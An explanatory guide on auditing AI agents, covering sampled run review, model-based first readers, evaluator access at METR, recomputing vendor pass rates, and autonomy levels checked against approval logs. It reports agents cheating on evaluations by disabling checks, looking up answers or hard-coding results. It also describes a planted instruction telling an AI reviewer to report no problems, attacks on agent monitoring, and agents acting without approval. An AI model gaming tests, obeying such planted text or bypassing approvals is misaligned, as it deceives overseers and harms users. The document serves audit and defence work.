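| Contains an irreversible action, such as an external email, a payment or a permanent deletion | 350 | 350 | 1 |
| Contains a refused, retried or unapproved action | 150 | 75 | 2 |
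| All others | 1,900 | 150 | 12.7 |

The team reads every run with an irreversible action because a single mistake can do serious harm. It reads half the runs with a refusal, retry or missing approval because problems are more likely in them. It reads a random sample of the ordinary runs. If it reads 150 of these and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the ordinary runs broke a rule, by the same calculation as for seeded actions (0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 4.8%).

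A program can check every recipient and grant in the irreversible actions, and a person can read the steps around each action, which takes 29 hours at five minutes a run. Reading the other 225 runs in full at ten minutes each takes about 38 hours. One person could finish the month's reading in under two weeks. If that is too much, the team can read the ordinary runs once a quarter, but it shouldn't cut back on checking the irreversible actions.

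The team has to weight its findings before it reports a rate. Suppose it finds violations in 4 of the 350 runs, 6 of the 75 and 1 of the 150:

4 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 1 × 12.7 ≈ 29 runs

That is about 1.2% of the 2,400 runs. Dividing the 11 violations by the 575 runs read would give 1.9%, which is too high because the team deliberately read a larger share of the risky runs. The estimate is uncertain, mainly because the team sampled only 150 of the 1,900 ordinary runs. It found 1 violation in that sample, so it can be 95% confident only that no more than about 60 of the 1,900 broke a rule.

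The plan depends on sorting the runs correctly. If the log omits an email, the run that sent it will look ordinary and the team will probably never read it. The team should therefore list irreversible actions from the mail gateway and other outside records as well as from the agent log. It should add any outside record with no matching run to the list of unresolved items.

The auditor should draw the sample after the month has ended and keep the random seed, the number that lets someone else reproduce the selection. If the vendor knows in advance which days or users the auditor will pick, it can take more care with those. It also helps to have a second person read about 30 of the same runs without seeing the first reader's verdicts. If the two readers often disagree about what counts as a violation, the rule needs rewriting before anyone reports a rate.

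When the team finds a violation, it should search the whole log for others with the same cause. An out-of-date address book, for example, could have misdirected dozens of emails. The report should list violations found this way separately from the random sample, because the team went looking for them and including them would distort the estimate.

A run with thousands of steps needs its own sampling plan. A reader can review every irreversible step, the steps just before and after each one, every refusal, and a random sample of the rest.

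### Language models as first readers

A language model can read all 1,900 ordinary runs in the time a person needs for a few of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI did much of the work of detecting and analyzing the July intrusion. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents also had to rely on AI for much of their reading, but they were less happy with the results. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that AI agents have much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

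The difference may lie partly in the questions. It is reasonable to use a model for the first reading when the question is narrow and a person can quickly check the answer. One such question is whether the agent retried a refused action with different content, and at which steps, because a person can open those steps and look. Whether the agent behaved responsibly is too broad a question and too hard to check quickly. A person should still read everything the model flags, as well as every run with an irreversible action. Auditors should not rely on a model alone to find evidence that someone has altered the record, because models did poorly at this in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

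Teams often judge such a reader by its false alarms, since those are what they see. To find out what it misses, they have to read some of the runs it passed. Suppose the model reads the 1,900 ordinary runs and flags 100. A person reads all 100 and confirms 5 violations. The team then draws 150 of the remaining 1,800 runs at random, reads them without the model's comments and finds 1 violation. Each run in this sample represents 12 others like it, counting itself, so the estimate is:

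1 × 12 = 12 missed violations

The model would then have caught 5 of about 17 violations, or 29%. This estimate is very rough because the sample contained only one violation. A 90% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 1 to 56. The team can narrow the range by pooling several months of samples, if neither the model nor its instructions changed during that time.

The team can measure the model's detection rate more quickly by planting violations. It copies 100 ordinary runs, inserts one violation into each copy, mixes the altered copies with unaltered ones and counts how many of the altered copies the model flags. If the model flags 80, its true detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the team still needs the random sample of passed runs. People should decide which runs contain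 a violation because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, someone who uses the same model to label the data and to audit it is grading that model's own output.

Neither method tests whether an agent could deliberately get past the reader, which requires someone to attempt it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A customer can do a small version of this by adding an instruction to a document, telling any AI that reads the run to report no problems. If the first reader follows it, the team should not use that reader on runs that contain documents from outsiders.

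The team has to repeat these measurements whenever the model changes, because a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. It should also find out whether the reader and the agent run on the same model, since that affects how independent the reading is.

### What METR asked for

METR has asked companies that develop advanced models for access to agents' runs and the systems behind them. Its request is probably the most specific so far, and much of it would also make sense in a contract with a smaller vendor.

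In October 2026, METR wrote that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, which quotes this, adds that such access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

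Giving an assessor the same access as an employee is a useful standard because it doesn't depend on a list of documents that the vendor can interpret narrowly. If the vendor's engineer would open the harness code and the configuration history to explain Friday's email, the assessor should be able to open them too. Private interviews matter because engineers often know which logs are unreliable and may not want to say so in front of a manager.

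The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR proposal that went further in one respect, asking that outside experts be allowed to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data. Running the model lets an investigator test an explanation. The law firm's auditor could repeat Friday's request 20 times in a test copy with outgoing email blocked, first with the old address book and then with a corrected one. If the newspaper's address appeared only with the old one, the auditor would have good evidence of the cause. This works only while the vendor still has the same model and configuration, so the auditor should ask for access early.

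Anthropic has granted METR much of what it wanted. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the withheld information. Other assessors get less, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

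OpenAI's terms of November 2026 are more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. METR will study one large training run, for which it can sample saved versions of the model, records of training and test runs, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. It may set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research, another assessor, can talk to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

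Apollo did secure some terms that any auditor could copy. Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. It may also explain how a redaction affects them. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for similar openness about the nature of an assessor's access and the broader terms of the evaluation. With that information, a customer can tell whether an assessor found no problem in the runs or never had access to them.

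But the law firm shouldn't expect such assessors to read its own agent's runs. Anthropic's agreement with METR bars even staff with employee-level access from seeing customer data, and the run that sent client records to a newspaper consists largely of customer data. An auditor can read that run only if the firm permits it and the vendor's contract requires the vendor to hand it over.

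## Checking a dashboard of pass rates

Most customers never read a vendor's test runs. They see a dashboard that reduces hundreds of runs to one percentage. Suppose the law firm's vendor reports that its document agent passed 394 of 400 test runs, or 98.5%. The firm can't judge that figure without answers to five questions, and the same questions apply to tests that someone runs for a certificate. These are the answers for this invented dashboard:

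| Question | Answer in the vendor's records |
|---|---|
| Which tasks did the agent attempt? | 40 tasks that the vendor wrote, with 10 counted runs of each |
| How many runs did the vendor start? | 431 |
| Which runs did it exclude? | 31, which it replaced with new runs |
| Which version of the agent ran? | 4.1.3 in 280 of the counted runs and 4.2.0, the version the firm uses, in 120 |
| Which grader decided? | A language model that read the agent's final message |

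### Recomputing the figure from the runs

International auditing standards require auditors to get evidence that a figure from a client's system is accurate and complete before relying on it. The most direct way is to recompute the figure from the source records. For example, an auditor who receives a client's report of unpaid invoices adds up the invoices and checks that none is missing.

The source records for a pass rate are the runs. The auditor should ask for a file with one row per run, giving the run number, the task, the versions of the agent and model, the start time, the grader's verdict and the reason for any exclusion. The total will probably match the dashboard, because counting rows is easy. Mistakes are more likely in choosing which rows to count. Gaps in the run numbers are one sign of missing runs. The auditor can also check the model provider's usage records and ask about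 any night when the test account was heavily used but no runs are listed.

In this case the file lists 431 runs. If all 31 excluded runs were failures, the agent passed 394 of 431, or 91.4%. Replacing excluded runs can also inflate the pass rate. If the vendor repeats each failed run once and counts only the second result, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed 99% of the time.

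Excluding some runs from a pass rate is fair. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On the three benchmarks where they looked for obstacles in the test setup, agents had met one, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. A run isn't evidence about the agent if the test environment crashes before the agent starts, but it is a failure if the agent repeats the same search until time runs out.

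Sometimes a tester has good reason to exclude whole tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and eight had database or grading errors. After they removed these tasks, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

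Those averages imply a rate of only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Broken tasks would produce a rate that low, but so would very hard ones, so a vendor that dropped its 25 hardest tasks would see a similar improvement. Kirgis and colleagues checked each suspect task by hand and classified its error. A vendor should likewise give a specific reason for each exclusion, and the auditor should open some of the excluded tasks to check the reasons.

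### How much 400 runs can establish

Even if every row is correct, 400 runs are only a sample of what the agent might do. The Wilson interval gives a range of true pass rates that are compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.985 and n = 400, the interval is about 96.8% to 99.3%. At those rates, about 14 to 65 of 2,000 monthly emails would go wrong.

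The simpler formula in many spreadsheets, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%. For 400 passes in 400 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail. A perfect score on n independent runs still allows a failure rate of up to about 3/n, by the same calculation as for seeded actions. That is about 0.75% for 400 runs and 6% for 50.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but the vendor ran 40 tasks ten times each. If the agent can't read scanned letters, for example, ten runs of a task with a scanned letter mostly reveal the same weakness ten times. They don't show how many of the firm's other tasks would cause trouble.

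How much this matters depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose all six come from one task, which the agent passed in only four of ten runs. The variation between the 40 tasks then gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 400 independent runs. That is about as precise as running 66 different tasks once each, and the interval widens to roughly 92% to 99.7%. If the six failures came from six different tasks, the interval would hardly change. The auditor therefore needs the results for each task.

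The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a more thorough method in its report AI 800-3, using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each test item and separates the sources of variation in the scores. NIST tried it on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A compliance team can get most of the benefit by asking for tests on more tasks instead of more runs of the same ones.

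### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs are instead useful for checking whether the agent is consistent. The law firm wants an agent that emails the right lawyer every time. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten and the runs are independent, it has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. To estimate it for a task with n runs, c of them successful, Kirgis and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. They then average over the tasks. If an agent passed a task in 9 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 for that task is 0.5.

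Two agents with the same average pass rate can differ a lot on pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of eight attempts. One may succeed 90% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The other may always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the firm can assign a person to the tasks it fails.

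A dashboard might instead show pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is easily confused with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@k is reasonable when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code. It's a poor measure for an agent that sends emails, because a failed first attempt may already have reached a newspaper.

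### When the grader is wrong

The vendor's grader reads only the agent's final message, so it may pass a run in which the agent says it sent the email but didn't. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures and never fails a good run, the observed failure rate of 1.5% is four-fifths of the true rate, which is 1.5% ÷ 0.8, or about 1.9%.

Graders also fail good runs. If this one fails 1% of them, most of the failures on the dashboard are false alarms. The observed failure rate is 0.8f + 0.01(1 − f), where f is the true failure rate. Setting this equal to 1.5% gives f ≈ 0.6%. When an agent seldom fails, a small false-alarm rate can distort the result more than a large miss rate, because there are many more good runs to misjudge. Even experienced testers make such errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one of METR's test suites that led to a 16% underestimate for a Claude model.

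People can estimate how many failures the grader missed by regrading a random sample of the passes, as they would for an AI reader. They should also regrade all six failures to find false alarms. In both cases, they should check the outcome, such as the email in the test inbox, as well as the final message.

### A claimed error rate below 1 in 100,000

In 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading AI output. The Attorney General concluded that the company's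 metrics were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate, according to Healthcare Dive.

By the 3/n rule, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the auditor finds one, the number rises to about 474,000. A physician who spent five minutes on each summary would need 25,000 hours to check the first 300,000, more than 12 years of full-time work.

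A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked clinical summaries at random, used a second AI to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent those to a physician. This saves a lot of reading, but if nobody reads the unflagged summaries, every error the second AI misses counts as a correct summary. If the second AI missed a fifth of the severe errors, Pieces would need about 375,000 summaries without a confirmed error instead of 300,000. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". Pieces said there was no industry-wide standard for classifying these errors, so a hospital couldn't have worked out the definition for itself.

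The settlement dealt mainly with disclosure, as WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains. It did not establish the true error rate or impose a fine. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric about its AI's output, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the metric, or hire an independent third-party auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products and may not misrepresent their accuracy or its testing methods.

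Rangel (2024) reports in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the settlement's duties run through 2029 with periodic monitoring by the state, although Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces could ask to end the agreement after one year. Any customer can ask its vendor for the same two disclosures: how each metric is defined and how it is calculated.

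### Passing by the wrong route

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still pass a run that should fail. Suppose a vendor's test asks the agent to email a summary to an outside lawyer, and the grader checks whether it reached the lawyer's inbox. An agent that emails the summary to everyone in the address book will pass. Anyone reading the trace would notice the problem immediately, but it isn't visible in the verdict.

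In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search for such cases in the past test transcripts of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. They call it evaluation cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it. The definition doesn't depend on what the model intended. These are the shares of transcripts in which an agent succeeded by cheating, and all of them are lower bounds:

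| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |

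Most of these shares are small, but when a pass rate is close to 100%, even a small share of unintended passes can outnumber the reported failures. If 4.8% of the vendor's 400 runs were unintended passes, that would be about 19 runs, more than three times the six failures on the dashboard. Office tasks may offer fewer shortcuts than security tasks, or different ones.

Kapoor and colleagues found similar behaviour by searching transcripts with an AI tool, and they checked a sample of the tool's findings by hand. On a benchmark of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which agents had located the official answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. They also found actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Many benchmarks give a score of zero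 both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number, so a pass rate doesn't show how bad the failures were.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters how an agent succeeds, though some people object that any success should count. They reason that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if circumstances changed slightly. That seems right for shortcuts like looking up the answers, because the law firm's case folders have no published answers to look up. It is less clear when an agent finds a better method than the tester had in mind, which is one reason to settle the rules in advance.

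CAISI had not always told models the rules. It hadn't told them, for instance, that they couldn't look up answers on Cybench. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating the rules in the task and then enforcing them, either by discarding runs that break them or by automatically marking those runs as failures. An auditor should prefer to count them as failures, because discarding them reduces the total number of runs. If a run took a shortcut that no rule prohibited, the auditor can report the pass rate both with and without it.

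CAISI's AI reviewers searched transcripts more reliably when given the intended solution and told whether the run had succeeded. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could dismiss false alarms more easily than they could find missed cases. An auditor of the vendor's tests could have a model flag every passing run in which the agent departed from the intended solution, and then read those runs.

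### Reading a pooled score

Some vendors sell tools that check agents, and these tools have scores too. A common claim is that they catch over-privilege, meaning an agent has more permissions than its task needs. CatchBench includes a board that tests this claim on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.

The board's measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged permissions that really are excessive) and recall (the share of excessive permissions that the tool flags):

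F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect tool scores 1. On the pooled data, a scanner that combines five simple rules scores 0.654, only slightly better than the 0.601 from flagging every permission as excessive. Flagging everything has perfect recall, so its score corresponds to a precision of about 43%. Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 91% for the scanner, which implies a precision of about 51%.

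Zhao gives the results for each source:

| Source | Rule scanner | Flag everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 | +0.060 |
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 | +0.257 |
| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 | −0.010 |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 | +0.211 |
| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.004 |
| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 | +0.079 |
| All six pooled | 0.654 | 0.601 | +0.053 |

A buyer who compared only the scanner's scores would misjudge where it is most useful. Its lowest score is 0.411 on n8n, a collection of workflow templates, but that is also where it most outperforms flagging every permission. Few permissions in the n8n data are excessive, so flagging them all produces mostly false alarms. On mcp, a set of tool servers, the scanner scores higher, at 0.644, but does slightly worse than flagging everything.

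The 0.961 on injecagent is misleading for another reason. Every configuration from that source lists the tool the user needs before the unnecessary ones. A rule that accepts the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names or permissions, finds all 510 excessive permissions with no false alarms and scores 1.000. A high score on this source may therefore reflect the order of the tools rather than skill at finding excessive permissions.

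The answer key is uncertain too. For crewai, n8n and mcp, language models decided which permissions were excessive. For sweagent, a permission counted as excessive if the agent hadn't used it in one recorded run. Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the permission was unnecessary. The agent might need it in a different run.

Zhao reran the board with every software component pinned to a fixed version, and the output matched the original byte for byte. A vendor should be able to offer the same. But recomputing a score confirms only the arithmetic, and here it would confirm both the 0.654 and the 0.961. The auditor should therefore ask for the results by source, a trivial baseline, and an explanation of how the correct answers were produced.

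### Different tasks and newer versions

Vendors often test agents on tidier work than customers give them. The law firm's real folders may contain scanned letters, contradictory instructions and references to two lawyers with the same surname. NIST's draft AI 200-2, which Zhao quotes, warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets."

Agents with similar pass rates can differ greatly on the kind of work a buyer needs. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tau-bench tasks in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break an airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5 on the corrected benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to the customer. An airline that expects persistent customers should care more about that difference than about the similar pass^5 scores.

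An agent may also have seen the test tasks before. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one agent supplied with the official tau-bench benchmark because its prompt contained examples from the test. They discovered this only after paying for the runs. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, though it will start with models that interpret images and text. A customer can do the same on a small scale with tasks from its own archive.

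Comparisons between vendors need the same test conditions as well as the same tasks. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, but learned from other testers' published transcripts that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow access.

A pass rate also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. On the law firm's dashboard, 280 of the 400 runs used version 4.1.3, which the firm no longer has. That version passed 278 runs (99.3%), while version 4.2.0 passed 116 of 120 (96.7%). The difference could be chance, but the firm should use the figure for 4.2.0, the version it has now. The underlying model can also change while the agent's version number stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name.

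To find out whether a new version is worse, the firm should run both versions on the same tasks and look at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose nine tasks pass only on the old version and one passes only on the new. If the versions were equally good, each of these ten differences would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The firm would have good reason to delay the update. Comparing the overall pass rates would be less sensitive, because most tasks give the same result on both versions.

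### The NIST drafts

Two NIST drafts from 2026 cover much of what is involved in checking pass rates. One of them, AI 800-2, is an initial public draft from CAISI on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, including those at companies that deploy AI, but expects procurement specialists to benefit too. The comment period ended on 31 March.

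AI 200-2 is broader. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals and covers agents among other systems. Comments on it closed on 6 October. The law firm would find AI 800-2 more useful for questioning the vendor's tests and AI 200-2 more useful for planning its own.

Neither draft is legally binding, so a vendor's claim to "follow NIST" means little unless the vendor names the document, the edition and the practices it applied. Guidance on agents is also spread across several documents. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document on automated evaluations, applies in part to agents but refers readers to AI 800-2 and other work for topics such as reliability and harness design.

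### Recomputing the rate, then rerunning the test

A compliance team or auditor can recompute the vendor's figure in this order:

1. Write down the definition of a pass, the rules of the tasks and the permitted reasons for excluding a run, and have the vendor confirm them before opening the results.
2. Get one row for every run the vendor started, and look for gaps.
3. Recount the passes and runs, and see whether they match the dashboard.
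4. Read every excluded run, and restore those in which the agent was at fault.
5. Keep only the version the customer uses.
6. Regrade the failures and a random sample of the passes, using the traces and the outcomes.
7. Calculate the interval, allowing for repeated tasks, and list the results for each task.

In the law firm's case, the auditor finds that the test environment crashed in 12 of the 31 excluded runs. In the other 19, the agent ran out of time, and eight of those runs were on version 4.2.0. After dropping the old version, the auditor has only 116 passes left, so she reads them all and finds three in which the agent broke a rule of the task.

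| Step | Passes | Runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on the dashboard | 394 | 400 | 98.5% |
| Restore the 19 runs in which the agent ran out of time | 394 | 419 | 94.0% |
| Keep only version 4.2.0 | 116 | 128 | 90.6% |
| Count the three rule-breaking passes as failures | 113 | 128 | 88.3% |

The interval for the last figure is about 82% to 93%, or wider if the failures cluster in a few tasks. The vendor could have reported all of this honestly, believing that timeouts were technical errors and that the two versions were similar enough to combine.

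The firm can then run the agent on its own tasks. It draws 150 finished jobs at random from its archive, replaces the clients' names and other identifying details, and writes down the acceptable outcomes and forbidden actions for each. It doesn't show the vendor the tasks beforehand. The agent runs each task once in a test copy with outgoing email blocked, and two people independently grade each run using its outcome and trace. To measure consistency, the firm also runs 20 of the tasks eight times each and reports those results separately.

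The runs should be cheap. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, so 150 runs at that price would cost under $300. The staff time to prepare and grade the tasks will cost much more, but the firm can reuse most of that work when the vendor releases a new version.

Suppose the agent passes 138 of the 150 tasks, or 92%, with an interval from about 86.5% to 95.4%. That is clearly worse than the 98.5% on the dashboard, perhaps because the firm's folders are messier than the vendor's. The 12 failures are worth reading closely. If nine of them involve scanned letters, the firm can have a person handle those folders until the vendor fixes the problem.

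## Checking the reported level of autonomy

After checking the pass rates, the law firm must also check the vendor's third screen, the autonomy view. Suppose it labels the document agent "tier 2" and lists the connected tools underneath.

The label gives only the level of autonomy that someone at the vendor or the firm declared. The agent's permissions determine what it could do, and its logs and the firm's outside records show what it did. The declared level, the permissions and the agent's actual behavior often differ. For example, an agent may have an official approval step that employees switched off in the first week.

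IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, also separates permissions from autonomy. It calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, so it has few permissions and a lot of autonomy.

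### The main scales

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels, each named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the law firm's agent would do |
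|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggest wording while a lawyer plans the work and writes the email |
| L2 | Collaborator | Summarise some papers while the lawyer works on others and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Lead the work, but ask the lawyer what the summary should emphasise |
| L4 | Approver | Work alone, and stop only for a password, a failure or approval of an important action |
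| L5 | Observer | Do everything alone, while the lawyer can only read the log or shut the agent down |

Singapore's framework draws on this scale but has four levels. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and a person can take over. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, and at the fourth it needs none.

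*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks, proposes five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. A T0 agent can only read and suggest, and a T1 agent helps with single actions that a person starts. A T2 agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A T4 agent acts without real-time approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits.

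Suppose the law firm's agent summarises folders on its own but needs a lawyer's approval for each email. It is L4 on the first scale because the lawyer is an approver, and T2 on the bank scale because a person approves every material action. It could be second or third level on Singapore's scale, depending on whether an email is a "significant" or a "critical" step. A buyer who wants nothing above level 3 would reject this agent on one scale and accept it on another. The number 4 is especially confusing because an L4 agent waits for approval of important actions, while a T4 agent never does. A4 on the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) means that the agent can also delegate its authority to other agents.

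Some writers use "autonomy level" to mean ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for example, defines it as the most complex work an agent can complete reliably without help. A vendor that advertises "high autonomy" in this sense is claiming that its agent is competent, but the firm can't tell from that claim whether the agent asks before it sends an email.

A single autonomy level may be too coarse to describe an agent, whichever scale is used. Singapore's framework describes an agent that Dayos, an automation company, uses for its own IT requests. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Vendors should therefore declare a level for each type of action and name the scale they used.

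### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

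The proposed test starts with no user help. If the agent reaches a set success rate on the tasks, it is rated L5. If not, the tester answers requests for approval, as an L4 user would, then offers advice, and continues down the scale until the agent succeeds. The test could expose an approval step that exists only as an instruction in the prompt. An agent that asks for approval to send an email, gets no answer and sends it anyway would pass the first round and be rated L5.

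The test mixes autonomy with ability, which the proposal otherwise separates. Suppose an agent emails files without asking but fails half its tasks because it writes poor summaries. It would fail the first round and might pass once a user gave it advice, so it could get a low autonomy level even though it acts alone. A tester should also count the important actions the agent takes without asking.

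Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that tests before deployment can't fully establish how autonomous an agent is in use, because the model, the user and the product together determine this. For example, an agent certified at L4 in March may have lost its real approver in April, when its users turned on automatic approval. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, recommends measuring autonomy while the agent works, because developers can adjust an agent to a desired range but can't guarantee that it will stay there.

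### One month of 12,000 actions

An auditor can calculate most of what matters from the logs. In an invented example, a law firm's agent took 12,000 actions in 1,500 runs in October. The vendor declared the agent T2, which means a person should have approved every material action. Before opening the log, the auditor and the vendor agreed to count an action as material if it changed something outside the agent's own workspace, and to accept only grants from the authorization server as approvals.

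| Type of action | Number | Approved beforehand | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, searching and drafting | 10,800 | Not required | – |
| Edits in the firm's document system | 690 | 276 | 40% |
| External emails | 480 | 456 | 95% |
| Permanent deletions | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| All material actions | 1,200 | 756 | 63% |

The declared tier is too low, because 444 material actions had no prior approval. A vendor could make this look harmless by reporting the 444 as only 3.7% of all 12,000 actions, most of which never needed approval.

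The 414 unapproved edits happened because employees had clicked "don't ask again". Many products offer a similar option. In Tencent's programming agent, for example, approval to edit files lasts for a session, and approval of a command can be permanent for a project, according to IMDA. Such standing permission doesn't meet the T2 definition, because nobody saw which document the agent was about to change. The vendor might reply that edits aren't material, since the document system keeps old versions, but even excluding the edits, 30 of 510 irreversible actions had no approval. Of these 30, 24 were emails sent by a scheduled job that skipped the approval step.

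The agent was actually at T3 or above for its edits, depending on whether it asked for help when uncertain. The L scale might not have revealed the problem, because an L4 user can choose which actions need approval. The agent would still have been L4 after employees removed edits from the approval list.

The auditor calculates five other measures:

| Measure | Result for October |
|---|---|
| Time from request to approval | Median 6 seconds; under 2 seconds for 227 of 756 approvals (30%) |
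| Longest stretch without human input | 3 hours 40 minutes, with 212 actions, 19 of them material |
| Human interventions | 90 in 1,500 runs, or 6 per hundred |
| Irreversible actions | 510 of 12,000, or 4.25% |
| Permissions never used | 15 of 25, or 60% |

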